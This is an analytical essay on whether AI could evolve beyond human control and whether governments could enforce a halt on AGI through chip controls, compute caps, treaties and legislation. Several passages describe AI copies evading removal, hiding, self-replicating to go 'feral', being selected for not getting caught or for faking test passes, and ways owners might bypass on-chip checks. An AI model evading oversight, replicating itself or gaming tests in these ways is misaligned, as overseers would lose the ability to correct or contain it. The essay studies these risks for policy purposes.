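### The warning about evolvable AI

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels call AI "evolvable" if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They warn in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* (2026) that current trends may soon produce such systems. A major transition is a deep reorganisation of life, such as the appearance of multicellular organisms. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight in nearly four billion years.

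Müller and colleagues distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which the systems that spread best become the most common. Breeding is already routine. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* cites AutoML-Zero, which started with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered central ideas in machine learning. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that such work mostly happens in closed test environments under human supervision, and they consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe.

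They also argue that an evolving AI would not need superior intelligence to do harm. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that first filled the air with oxygen, made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life without intending to. The ability to evolve may therefore be a more important milestone than AGI. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that physical robots could do significant harm with only the intelligence of an animal.

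These examples are good evidence against a threshold at human or primate level. They are weaker evidence that AI will soon become dangerous, because the rabies virus had a very long time to adapt to mammals. People can also control rabies. *Heterogeneity in the spread and control of infectious disease* uses a model in which each infected dog infects 1.2 others on average if none are vaccinated. If vaccination is spread evenly, protecting just over one dog in six brings that number below one, and the disease dies out.

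Müller and colleagues' main worry about control is that an imperfect attempt to remove evolving AI would leave the copies that are best at evading it, just as an antibiotic that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, therefore concludes that human control of AI reproduction must be centralised and "absolute and complete". Müller and colleagues would require human approval before an AI could deploy itself, and would have people track adapters and merged models, which combine the weights of several other models.

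Whether control really has to be perfect depends on how often useful variants appear. In the growth model, *N*₀ copies die out if people remove them at a higher daily rate (*d*) than they multiply (*b*), but before they do they create about

*N*₀ × *b* / (*d* − *b*)

new ones. If *N*₀ is 1,000, *b* is 0.10 and *d* is 0.12, that is 5,000. Now suppose that one new copy in 10,000 is better at hiding, so that people remove it and its descendants at a rate of only 0.05. The chance that such a line establishes itself is then about 22%. If people removed the ordinary copies at a rate of 0.30, there would be only 500 new ones, and the chance would be about 2.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that imperfect control can succeed if it is fast, and that a slow response gives the copies more chances to produce one that evades it.

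### Whether competition makes AI selfish

Hendrycks expects evolution to make AI selfish, meaning that it will behave in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear.

He thinks competition between companies and between countries will have a similar effect on AI. Suppose one company tells its AI not to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. They will also give their AI systems more authority, because checking every decision is slow. On this argument, it isn't enough for some developers to build considerate AI, because less considerate systems will outcompete it.

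Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks confuses two kinds of selection. Breeding dogs and letting wolves fight for food both meet Lewontin's conditions, but they produce very different animals. Breeders usually kill aggressive dogs or keep them from reproducing, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. AI companies similarly try to weed out models that deceive or disobey, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

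Boudry and Friederich add that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and engineers understand it much less well. They also do not equate "domesticated" with safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight and an army could breed AI to kill.

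This is a good answer to the claim that selection produces selfishness by default, but it is less reassuring about what breeders will get. Pilgrim and colleagues set a simple rule about cost and got agents that were nearly always wrong. Developers who reward an AI for passing tests may likewise favour one that fakes a pass.

Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe. Müller and colleagues argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers will have to judge increasingly complex AI by its outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures easy to miss. For example, if a model fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, but a million uses will produce about 100 disasters. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that farmers bred animals for millennia without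 knowing genetics. However, a farmer's mistakes usually affected one herd, while a flaw in a widely used model could cause harm wherever the model is used.

The two sides also disagree about whether selecting AI for intelligence makes it harder to control. Müller and colleagues point out that farmers have selected for traits such as more milk or larger fruit, which do not help a cow or a plant escape, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess. The models that broke into real companies in 2026 used general skills, which made them hard to contain whether or not they had a drive to escape.

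### What would turn breeding into wild selection

Boudry develops the comparison in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026) and in a fuller version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* An animal becomes feral when it escapes and chooses its own mates, so that people no longer control its reproduction. By this standard, AI would become feral once it copied itself without human supervision. If the copies also varied, blind selection could then begin.

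Müller and colleagues think current research is getting closer to evolution outside human control. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI coding agents produce modified versions of themselves, which the system tests. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, so this is still breeding. Thousands of users also modify open-weight models for their own purposes. Müller and colleagues regard this as closer to ecology than to husbandry, but Boudry considers it breeding too, and compares the users to medieval farmers, who each bred their own crops without a central plan.

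Boudry is right as long as somebody chooses which version to run next. A user who modifies a model to evade filters is still choosing, as a breeder does, though with bad intentions. The same user could replace breeding with natural selection by giving the model money and a server and leaving it to spread, because which versions multiplied would then depend on which ones survived.

Rana and Singh propose checking for that change directly by asking whether an AI system can create new instances of itself, pass on changes, produce variations, face pressures that favour some variations, and reach outside resources such as cloud computers. Researchers have demonstrated several of these properties separately. The models that Air and colleagues tested could copy themselves from one computer to another, but the experiment did not make the copies vary. Pilgrim's agents varied but could not spread by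 themselves.

Boudry nevertheless thinks AI will probably become feral at some point, through accident or malice, and would then be very hard to eradicate. He supports banning the release of self-replicating agents. But he expects an arms race without a permanent winner, as with computer viruses, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

Neither comparison is entirely reassuring. People write new computer viruses, so decades of surviving them show little about programs that evolve by themselves. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, but the same would be true of AI only while it depended on people. A reader of Boudry's essay offers better grounds for hope, pointing out that feral dogs still behave much like pets because they inherit the traits breeders selected. Escaped AI would also start with the habits its developers had trained into it, though it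 might lose any that made it less likely to spread.

### How fast copies could evolve

Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and that AI systems might modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. A simple calculation shows the effect of generation time. Suppose that one individual in 1,000 has an inherited trait that lets it leave 10% more offspring than the others. The trait will reach half the population after

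ln(999) / ln(1.1) ≈ 73 generations

The table shows how long this would take. The AI figures are illustrative, and the rabies figure uses the model above, in which an average of 24 days pass between one dog's infection and the next.

| Population | One generation | Time for the trait to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| AI copied every hour | 1 hour | 3 days |
| AI retrained for each generation | 3 days | 7 months |
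| AI copied every ten days | 10 days | 2 years |
| Rabies virus in dogs | 24 days | 5 years |
| Humans | 25 years | 1,800 years |

The hourly figure is probably too fast for AI in the wild. A program can edit itself in a second, but selection can act only once the edit has affected how well the program survives or spreads. For example, a copy that finds a new way to earn money must run long enough to earn some before selection can favor it.

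Changing a large model's weights also takes a lot of computation. Training a leading model of early 2025 took 10²⁵ operations at the low end, which would keep a chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second busy for about 800 years. A data centre with 20,000 such chips could finish in about two weeks, but an escaped AI would have to find thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and would need them again for every variant it tried. Hintze found that even one of the smallest ready-made language models, with 0.6 billion parameters, would need billions of tokens and days of chip time to pass on only part of its knowledge to a successor.

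For now, wild AI would probably evolve mainly through changes to its instructions, memories, tools and adapters. These changes could make it better at hiding or making money without making it much more intelligent.

Müller and colleagues reply persuasively that AI does not have to rely on lucky accidents. Copies could pass on what they had learned and borrow useful code from other programs, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from one another. They could also design their own improvements. Random errors ruined the simplest of Hintze's programs, but a model that is good at programming can make changes that work. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) likewise distinguishes Darwinian selection among variants from inheriting learned improvements and from evolution that the agents direct themselves.

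Boudry and Friederich say that an AI that planned its own development would not be subject to blind selection, so there would be no special reason to expect it to become selfish. That may be true, but people would still have lost control of its development.

### What earlier digital organisms evolved

Researchers have been watching programs evolve since 1990, when the biologist Tom Ray created Tierra, a population of self-copying programs. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) describes how the system deleted older programs to make room for new ones when the memory was full, and sometimes introduced random errors into the copies. Ray set no goal, but the programs evolved to copy themselves faster. Short parasites appeared that could reproduce only by using the copying code of longer programs. Some hosts became resistant, and "hyperparasites" then evolved to exploit the parasites.

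Ray's Tierra shows that selfish behaviour can evolve in software without anyone designing it. But Ray had made evolution easy. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) notes that his programs, unlike computer viruses, ran on simulated machines built to allow it.

Tierra also did not produce anything like general intelligence. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) reports that complexity did not increase because smaller programs took less time to copy, which gave them an advantage. A later system, Avida, let programs reproduce faster if they solved problems researchers had set. Its programs became more complex for a while and then levelled off. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports that neither system kept producing new forms indefinitely, probably because the programs soon exhausted the possibilities of a simple environment.

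The internet is a much richer environment, so escaped AI might not level off so soon. It would still be under pressure to become smaller and cheaper, since each copy would have to buy or steal computing power. Greater intelligence would spread only if it brought in more than it cost. An AI that supported itself by solving hard problems for customers might become more capable, like the agents that Pilgrim and colleagues fined for mistakes, while one that sent out millions of crude scams might become less capable.

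## Whether AGI development can be stopped in practice

A company with a large data centre is much more likely to build the first AGI than a population of escaped programs, so governments that wanted to prevent AGI would mainly have to stop companies. They could try to control chips, data centres, training runs, research or released models, some of which are far easier to control than others.

### What a ban could act on

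Chips are the easiest input to control because so few companies can make them. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print those processors. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory that the chips need. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre, though China is developing its own supply chain.

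Inspectors would also have to find the chips that companies already own. Scher and colleagues measure chip clusters in H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether clusters of 1,000 could be found, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

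A government that knows where the chips are can check whether anyone is using them for a large training run. Research is harder to monitor, because a new training method is only an idea and may need few chips to test. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Released models are the hardest to control, because nobody can recall them.

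### Aguirre's caps and hardware checks

Aguirre proposes two caps on computation. The first limits the total used to produce any AI output, including training the model, to 10²⁷ operations. The second limits any system to 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s, and is meant to stop an AI from thinking much faster than people can follow. Developers would have to report any system above a hundredth of either cap.

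He would build much of the enforcement into the chips. Each one would hold a secret key for signing messages, as many phones already do, and this would make several checks possible:

- **Location.** A trusted station sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres.
- **Connections.** The chip links only to other chips on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
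- **Metering.** The chip does a licensed amount of computing and then stops until someone renews the licence.
- **Proof of training.** The chip produces a record, which nobody can forge, of the code, data and compute that went into a model.

Aguirre says current chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have flaws that would let an owner bypass remote checks. They cite an estimate that ideal mechanisms, which could withstand covert tampering by a capable government, would take two to five years to develop. Both can be right, because a company that mostly obeys the law is much easier to police than a rival state. An agreement between the United States and China would need the stronger mechanisms or inspectors on site.

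Aguirre's caps would not prevent AGI by themselves. The training cap he proposed in March 2025 was 10 to 100 times the compute he thought the leading models had used. He calls compute a blunt measure and says a cap is unlikely to stop a dangerous AGI unless it is quite low. He intends the caps mainly to block superintelligence and relies on liability and licensing to deter AGI.

### The limits in the draft treaty

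The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. It would ban training runs of 10²⁴ operations or more, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and give written approval, and developers could use only methods on an approved list.

Within 120 days, governments would have to make sure that every cluster of more than 16 H100s was at a declared site that inspectors could visit. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Scher and colleagues chose the number partly because a forbidden training run would take so long on such a small cluster. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach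 10²² operations in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

Larger hidden clusters would be a more serious problem because, at the same speed, 100 H100s would reach the forbidden level in about four months, and 1,000 would reach it in 12 days. Scher and colleagues are least sure that anyone could find clusters of these sizes. They propose that governments search sales records, require owners to report their chips and protect whistleblowers, but a determined state could still hide a cluster of a few hundred chips.

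Inspectors at the declared sites would have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but not train a large model. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they could not verify what a chip was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

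One assumption behind these checks is out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not obviously do enough AI research to bring superintelligence much closer, so inspectors did not need to know what a running model was working on. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so a halt today would have to cover some uses of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring those uses to be more invasive and much harder.

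The treaty would also leave the chips in place so that people could keep using current AI. A government that abandoned the agreement could start a large training run almost at once, leaving other countries little time to respond. Scher and colleagues say that if governments dismantled the chips and the chip factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Dismantling them would be safer, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

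### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

A compute limit restricts what goes into a model, while governments actually care about what the model can do. Developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so they need less compute each year to reach the same ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *a* each year, a system that now takes *R* operations to train will fit under a limit of *C* after

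*t* = ln(*R*/*C*) / ln(*a*)

years. Suppose that a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations today and that the limit is 10²⁴. The requirement then has to fall by a factor of 1,000.

The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter from a research group that tracks AI, is that the requirement falls tenfold each year. At that rate, the treaty's limit would keep the system out of reach for three years. The newsletter gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold, and other estimates also vary widely:

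| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the figure comes from | Time until the system fits under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 10 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 3 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI, December 2025 | 2.3 years |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 1.8 years |

The 20-fold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which appeared a month after the draft treaty. The figure measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing AI ability. If it is right, the treaty's limit would last little more than a third as long as the treaty's own figure implies.

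Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improved. By Epoch AI's best guess, they would have to cut it from 10²⁴ to 10²² within two years to keep the same protection. But 16 unmonitored H100s can reach 10²² in a week, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research too. They add that progress can come in jumps, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone (the design behind modern language models) cut the compute requirement sevenfold.

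Progress would probably slow during a halt, however, even without a ban on research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains come from a few innovations that help large training runs much more than small ones. It estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade for the largest runs, while the gain for tiny runs of 10¹⁶ operations could be as little as 20-fold. If developers could no longer train large models, they would lose much of the benefit of such innovations. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and the results for larger runs are extrapolations.

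Epoch AI thinks better data also explains much of the progress. Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the compute. A halt would prevent anyone from training stronger models to distill, but developers could keep distilling existing ones. The limit might therefore weaken quickly at first and more slowly later.

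### Whether an ordinary computer could run AGI

All these controls depend on AGI needing unusual hardware. *Is it possible to prevent AGI?*, a forum post, argues that it may not, because almost any computer from the past decade with four gigabytes of memory can run a language model that converses at least as well as a ten-year-old. According to the post, ordinary computers could run AGI if someone wrote the right software, so governments would have to restrict both computers and knowledge. It describes stopping AGI as nearly impossible.

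A chatbot running on a laptop is weak evidence for this, since holding a conversation is much easier than doing a scientist's job. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a better case in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gives a 75% chance that a single gaming computer with an RTX 4090, NVIDIA's best consumer graphics card at the time, could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He assumes that people have had a few years to refine the software after learning how to build such an AGI.

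Byrnes estimates that the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of at most 10¹⁴ signals a second. He allows one arithmetic operation per signal, or 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the RTX 4090 can perform about 8 × 10¹³. He thinks the real requirement is lower, because a program could do what the brain does without imitating every neuron, just as a computer can multiply two numbers without simulating a pocket calculator's circuits.

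Memory is a weaker part of the argument. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, within the 16 gigabytes he assumed the computer had. He later raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books, but he kept his overall estimate. His biggest doubt is that researchers might miss some efficient principle the brain uses and make up for it with far more hardware.

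Other estimates differ enormously:

| Estimate | Hardware needed to run AGI |
|---|---|
| Median of 108 forecasters on the website Metaculus | 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 300 H100s |
| Byrnes | One RTX 4090, or about a twelfth of an H100 |
| Yudkowsky | Perhaps a home computer from 1995 |
| Author of the forum post | Possibly anything stronger than a home computer from about 1985 |

The forecasters were predicting what running AGI would require five years after its first demonstration, and Byrnes notes that they had a much less capable system in mind than he did. The draft treaty would cover any cluster able to run AGI if the forecasters are right, but if Byrnes is right, governments would have to monitor gaming computers. Shops had already sold about 130,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards when he wrote.

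The two lowest figures matter less for policy. Yudkowsky was guessing where human ingenuity might eventually level off, perhaps after a hundred or a thousand years of work, and Byrnes knew of no written justification for the guess. The 1985 figure is a safety margin. The author would feel sure AGI was impossible only if computers were no more powerful than that. Limiting computers to that level would require governments to confiscate nearly every computer and phone in the world, which no government will do because of one person's estimate.

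### Running a model and training one

Even if Byrnes is right about running AGI, training it first would take vastly more computing power with present methods. An RTX 4090 working at full speed would need at least 3,800 years to train a leading model of early 2025. The forum post accepts this distinction and adds that even a powerful home computer would probably need a decade or so to train a fairly small language model.

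A ban on training could therefore work even if AGI would run on a laptop, provided it came before anyone trained one. After that, other people could run the AGI from a single stolen or published set of weights. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason not to postpone a halt. If a model is dangerous to run, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as the few who could train another.

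Running a model also becomes cheaper quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If the first AGI cost $1,000 an hour to run, a fivefold yearly fall would bring that down to $8 within three years.

Byrnes doubts that training will always need so much more computing than running a trained model. Raising a baby to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. He cites an estimate that the ratio for AI could be several hundred million. If researchers discovered how to make AI learn as efficiently as people do, 20 gaming computers might train an AGI in a year, and limits on large clusters would not prevent it. Nobody knows how to do this yet, so the possibility is a reason to restrict research into new methods, but it does not show that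 limits on compute are useless now.

### Models that anyone can already download

Open-weight models leave governments fewer options because users already have the result of the expensive training. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured their lag behind closed models on 3 December 2026, using an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

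The lag depends on what people measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. This suggests that developers of open models tune them to the public tests, so Raschka's three months may be too short. AI companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the true gap is longer still.

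Many of these models are small enough to run at home. Epoch AI found that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier, though perhaps not in everyday use. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a Hugging Face community article (2026), tracks the best open model that fits on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best model's score on one index rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026, while the laptop's memory stayed the same.

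Suppose a closed laboratory trained an AGI and governments then decided that nobody else should have one. If the usual lag held, governments would have three to ten months before anyone could download a system of similar ability. They would have to stop every developer that might release one within that time, including those in countries that wanted to catch up.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using weights that are already public, so their proposed treaty would instead limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks, so inspectors might not notice someone who broke it. Smaller changes, such as removing a model's safeguards, take far less compute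 and would be almost impossible to prevent.

A government could forbid future releases of open models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would harm universities and small companies, which depend on open models, and it would not remove the copies people already have.

### Why enforcement gets harder

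As algorithms improve, training a model takes fewer chips, so inspectors must be able to detect smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 but only about 1,000 two years later. That assumes algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At Epoch AI's tenfold rate, training would take 1,000 chips after one year and 100 after two. By the estimates of Scher and colleagues, intelligence services could probably find the original cluster but might well miss the smaller one that replaced it. Computing power per dollar also rises by about 30% each year, so more people can afford a cluster of any given power.

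Other changes also make a halt harder to enforce. Companies install more chips every year, so inspectors would have more to find. Governments that come to see AI as decisive for their security may build secret data centres, which Scher and colleagues think probably did not exist on a large scale in 2025. Aguirre also expects compute caps to become harder to maintain, though he thinks they would still gain valuable time.

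Better ways of checking chips could partly offset this. If engineers finish secure on-chip controls within a few years, governments that wait will have tools that don't exist today. Owners would still have to install them, which Scher and colleagues expect to take only one or two years if governments already know where the chips are. Governments could start registering chips now without banning anything, which would make any later limit much easier to enforce.

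A halt on the largest training runs is probably still enforceable if the United States and China both want it. It will get harder to enforce each year, and much harder once someone has trained an AGI that runs on common hardware. This is a reason to decide early even if no AI ever copies itself across the internet. Unlike the primate-level argument, it implies no single deadline, because governments that decide late can still act if they are willing to inspect smaller clusters and eventually private computers. It also matters only to people who might want a ban, since a government that is certain it wants AGI built loses nothing if a ban becomes impossible to enforce.

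## Whether governments will agree to stop it

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a halt to the largest training runs, and no country has banned AGI or superintelligence. Legislators in Washington and London have put forward bills that would impose such a ban, but weaker proposals are more likely to become law.

### Two bills to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill with Representative Greg Casar on 23 September. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system.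 Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The ban would cover more than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would include AGI, so if Jensen Huang is right that AGI has already arrived, the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of products that people use now. Cappelletti's narrower definition requires a system to exceed human ability, and the difference would matter a great deal in court.

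Cappelletti gives the bill little chance in a Congress that Republicans control. Even modest AI bills have stalled there. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved 11 of them over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats take over Congress in January, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs, and President Trump could veto whatever passed.

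An older bill from Sanders, which the U.S. Senate (2026) referred to a committee in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. That would limit the growth of compute, but companies could keep training models in their existing data centres.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. Andrea Miotti's group ControlAI wrote it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as any AI that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who developed one could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18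 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would normally have the model destroyed.

ControlAI's draft would also restrict much weaker systems. Developers would have to take precautions against materially improving an AI's ability to hack, manipulate people, obtain money or develop dangerous technology by itself. Automating AI research would be a crime. An AI would need to hack or obtain money to spread across the internet, so this bill comes closer than the American ones to what would be needed if the timing argument is right. It could also restrict a lot of ordinary work. AIs that are better at programming tend to be better at hacking, so a company that improved its coding assistant might unintentionally break the rules.

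More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill and to seek a treaty while Britain holds the G20 presidency next year. The government refused, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Ministers were considering narrower national security measures, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The Commons was due to debate the bill on 13 November but probably did not, because Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a different debate, on 19 November, as the chamber's first on the subject. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without the government's help.

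### Bills that would license AI

Members of Congress have made three other serious proposals for frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block a dangerous model. The table compares them with the Sanders bill, as they stood on 4 December.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Stops it: permanent ban on superintelligence, pause on other advanced AI |
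| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Licenses it, but regulators could also limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Licenses the release of advanced models |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Requires evaluations but sets no binding federal safety standards |

Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before it released a model. This leaves a gap if the company can use the unreleased model to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act would address this by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI, a Commerce Department body, could also require "meaningful human oversight" and limit the growth of capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

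The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost as soon as the law passed, but most of the other measures would not start until 18 months after it passed, in mid-2028 at the earliest.

Laws already in force require less. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not limit what the models can do. California has a law on independent oversight of AI companies, and in September its governor signed an order to put the law into effect sooner.

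### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September it announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because it refers to AI in general, which Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier would be renamed "super intelligence". The Accord does not forbid anyone to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose auditors a month before the deadline for deciding what those auditors will check. Missing either deadline would break no law. Auditors might find serious faults, and publishing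 them would embarrass the company, but each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under laws that punish false accounts.

### The United Nations and China

*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September. On the 21st, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", the French and Finnish presidents pressed for stronger controls, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei then asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted licensing, liability and a halt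 to AI that improves itself.

No country committed at the UN to stopping anything. The twenty-two countries are only about a ninth of the membership, and a declaration on human control is easy to sign, since even a government racing to build AGI can say it intends to stay in control.

China's government says much the same about control. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control, a phrase that also appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative his government published in 2023. The initiative objects to countries forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI, and in 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. So Amodei's plan for democracies to agree among themselves first was bound to be unwelcome in Beijing. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes the response of foreign ministry spokesman Guo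 Jiakun, who criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

None of these statements calls for a halt or rules one out. China might gain more from a halt than the United States, because it has fewer advanced chips and its best models are some months behind. A limit that applied equally to both would stop the gap from widening. But it would also preserve the US lead in chips, and Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that this was its purpose.

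### The rivalry as a game

Each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose a country gains 10 points if it alone builds AGI and loses 10 if only its rival does. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so these gains and losses average out to zero. Whether one country races or both do, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which each loses 100 points. If both stop, each gets zero. These numbers are invented to illustrate the incentives.

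| A country's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if *p* is 1% | Payoff if *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Stop | 8.9 | −12 |
| Stop | Race | −10.9 | −28 |
| Race | Race | −1 | −20 |

At a 1% risk, the two countries face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing brings it 8.9 points instead of 0 if the rival stops, and −1 instead of −10.9 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get −1, although each would get 0 if both stopped.

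At a 20% risk, a country whose rival has stopped does better by stopping too. But if the rival races, it should still race, because a catastrophe would reach it either way and it might as well have a chance of winning. The change comes when *p* passes one in eleven, or about 9%. Above that level, a country should stop if it thinks the probability that its rival will stop is greater than

(1 − *p*) / (10*p*)

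If the risk is 10%, a government has to be 90% sure that its rival will also stop. At 20% it needs to be only 40% sure, and at 50% only 10% sure.

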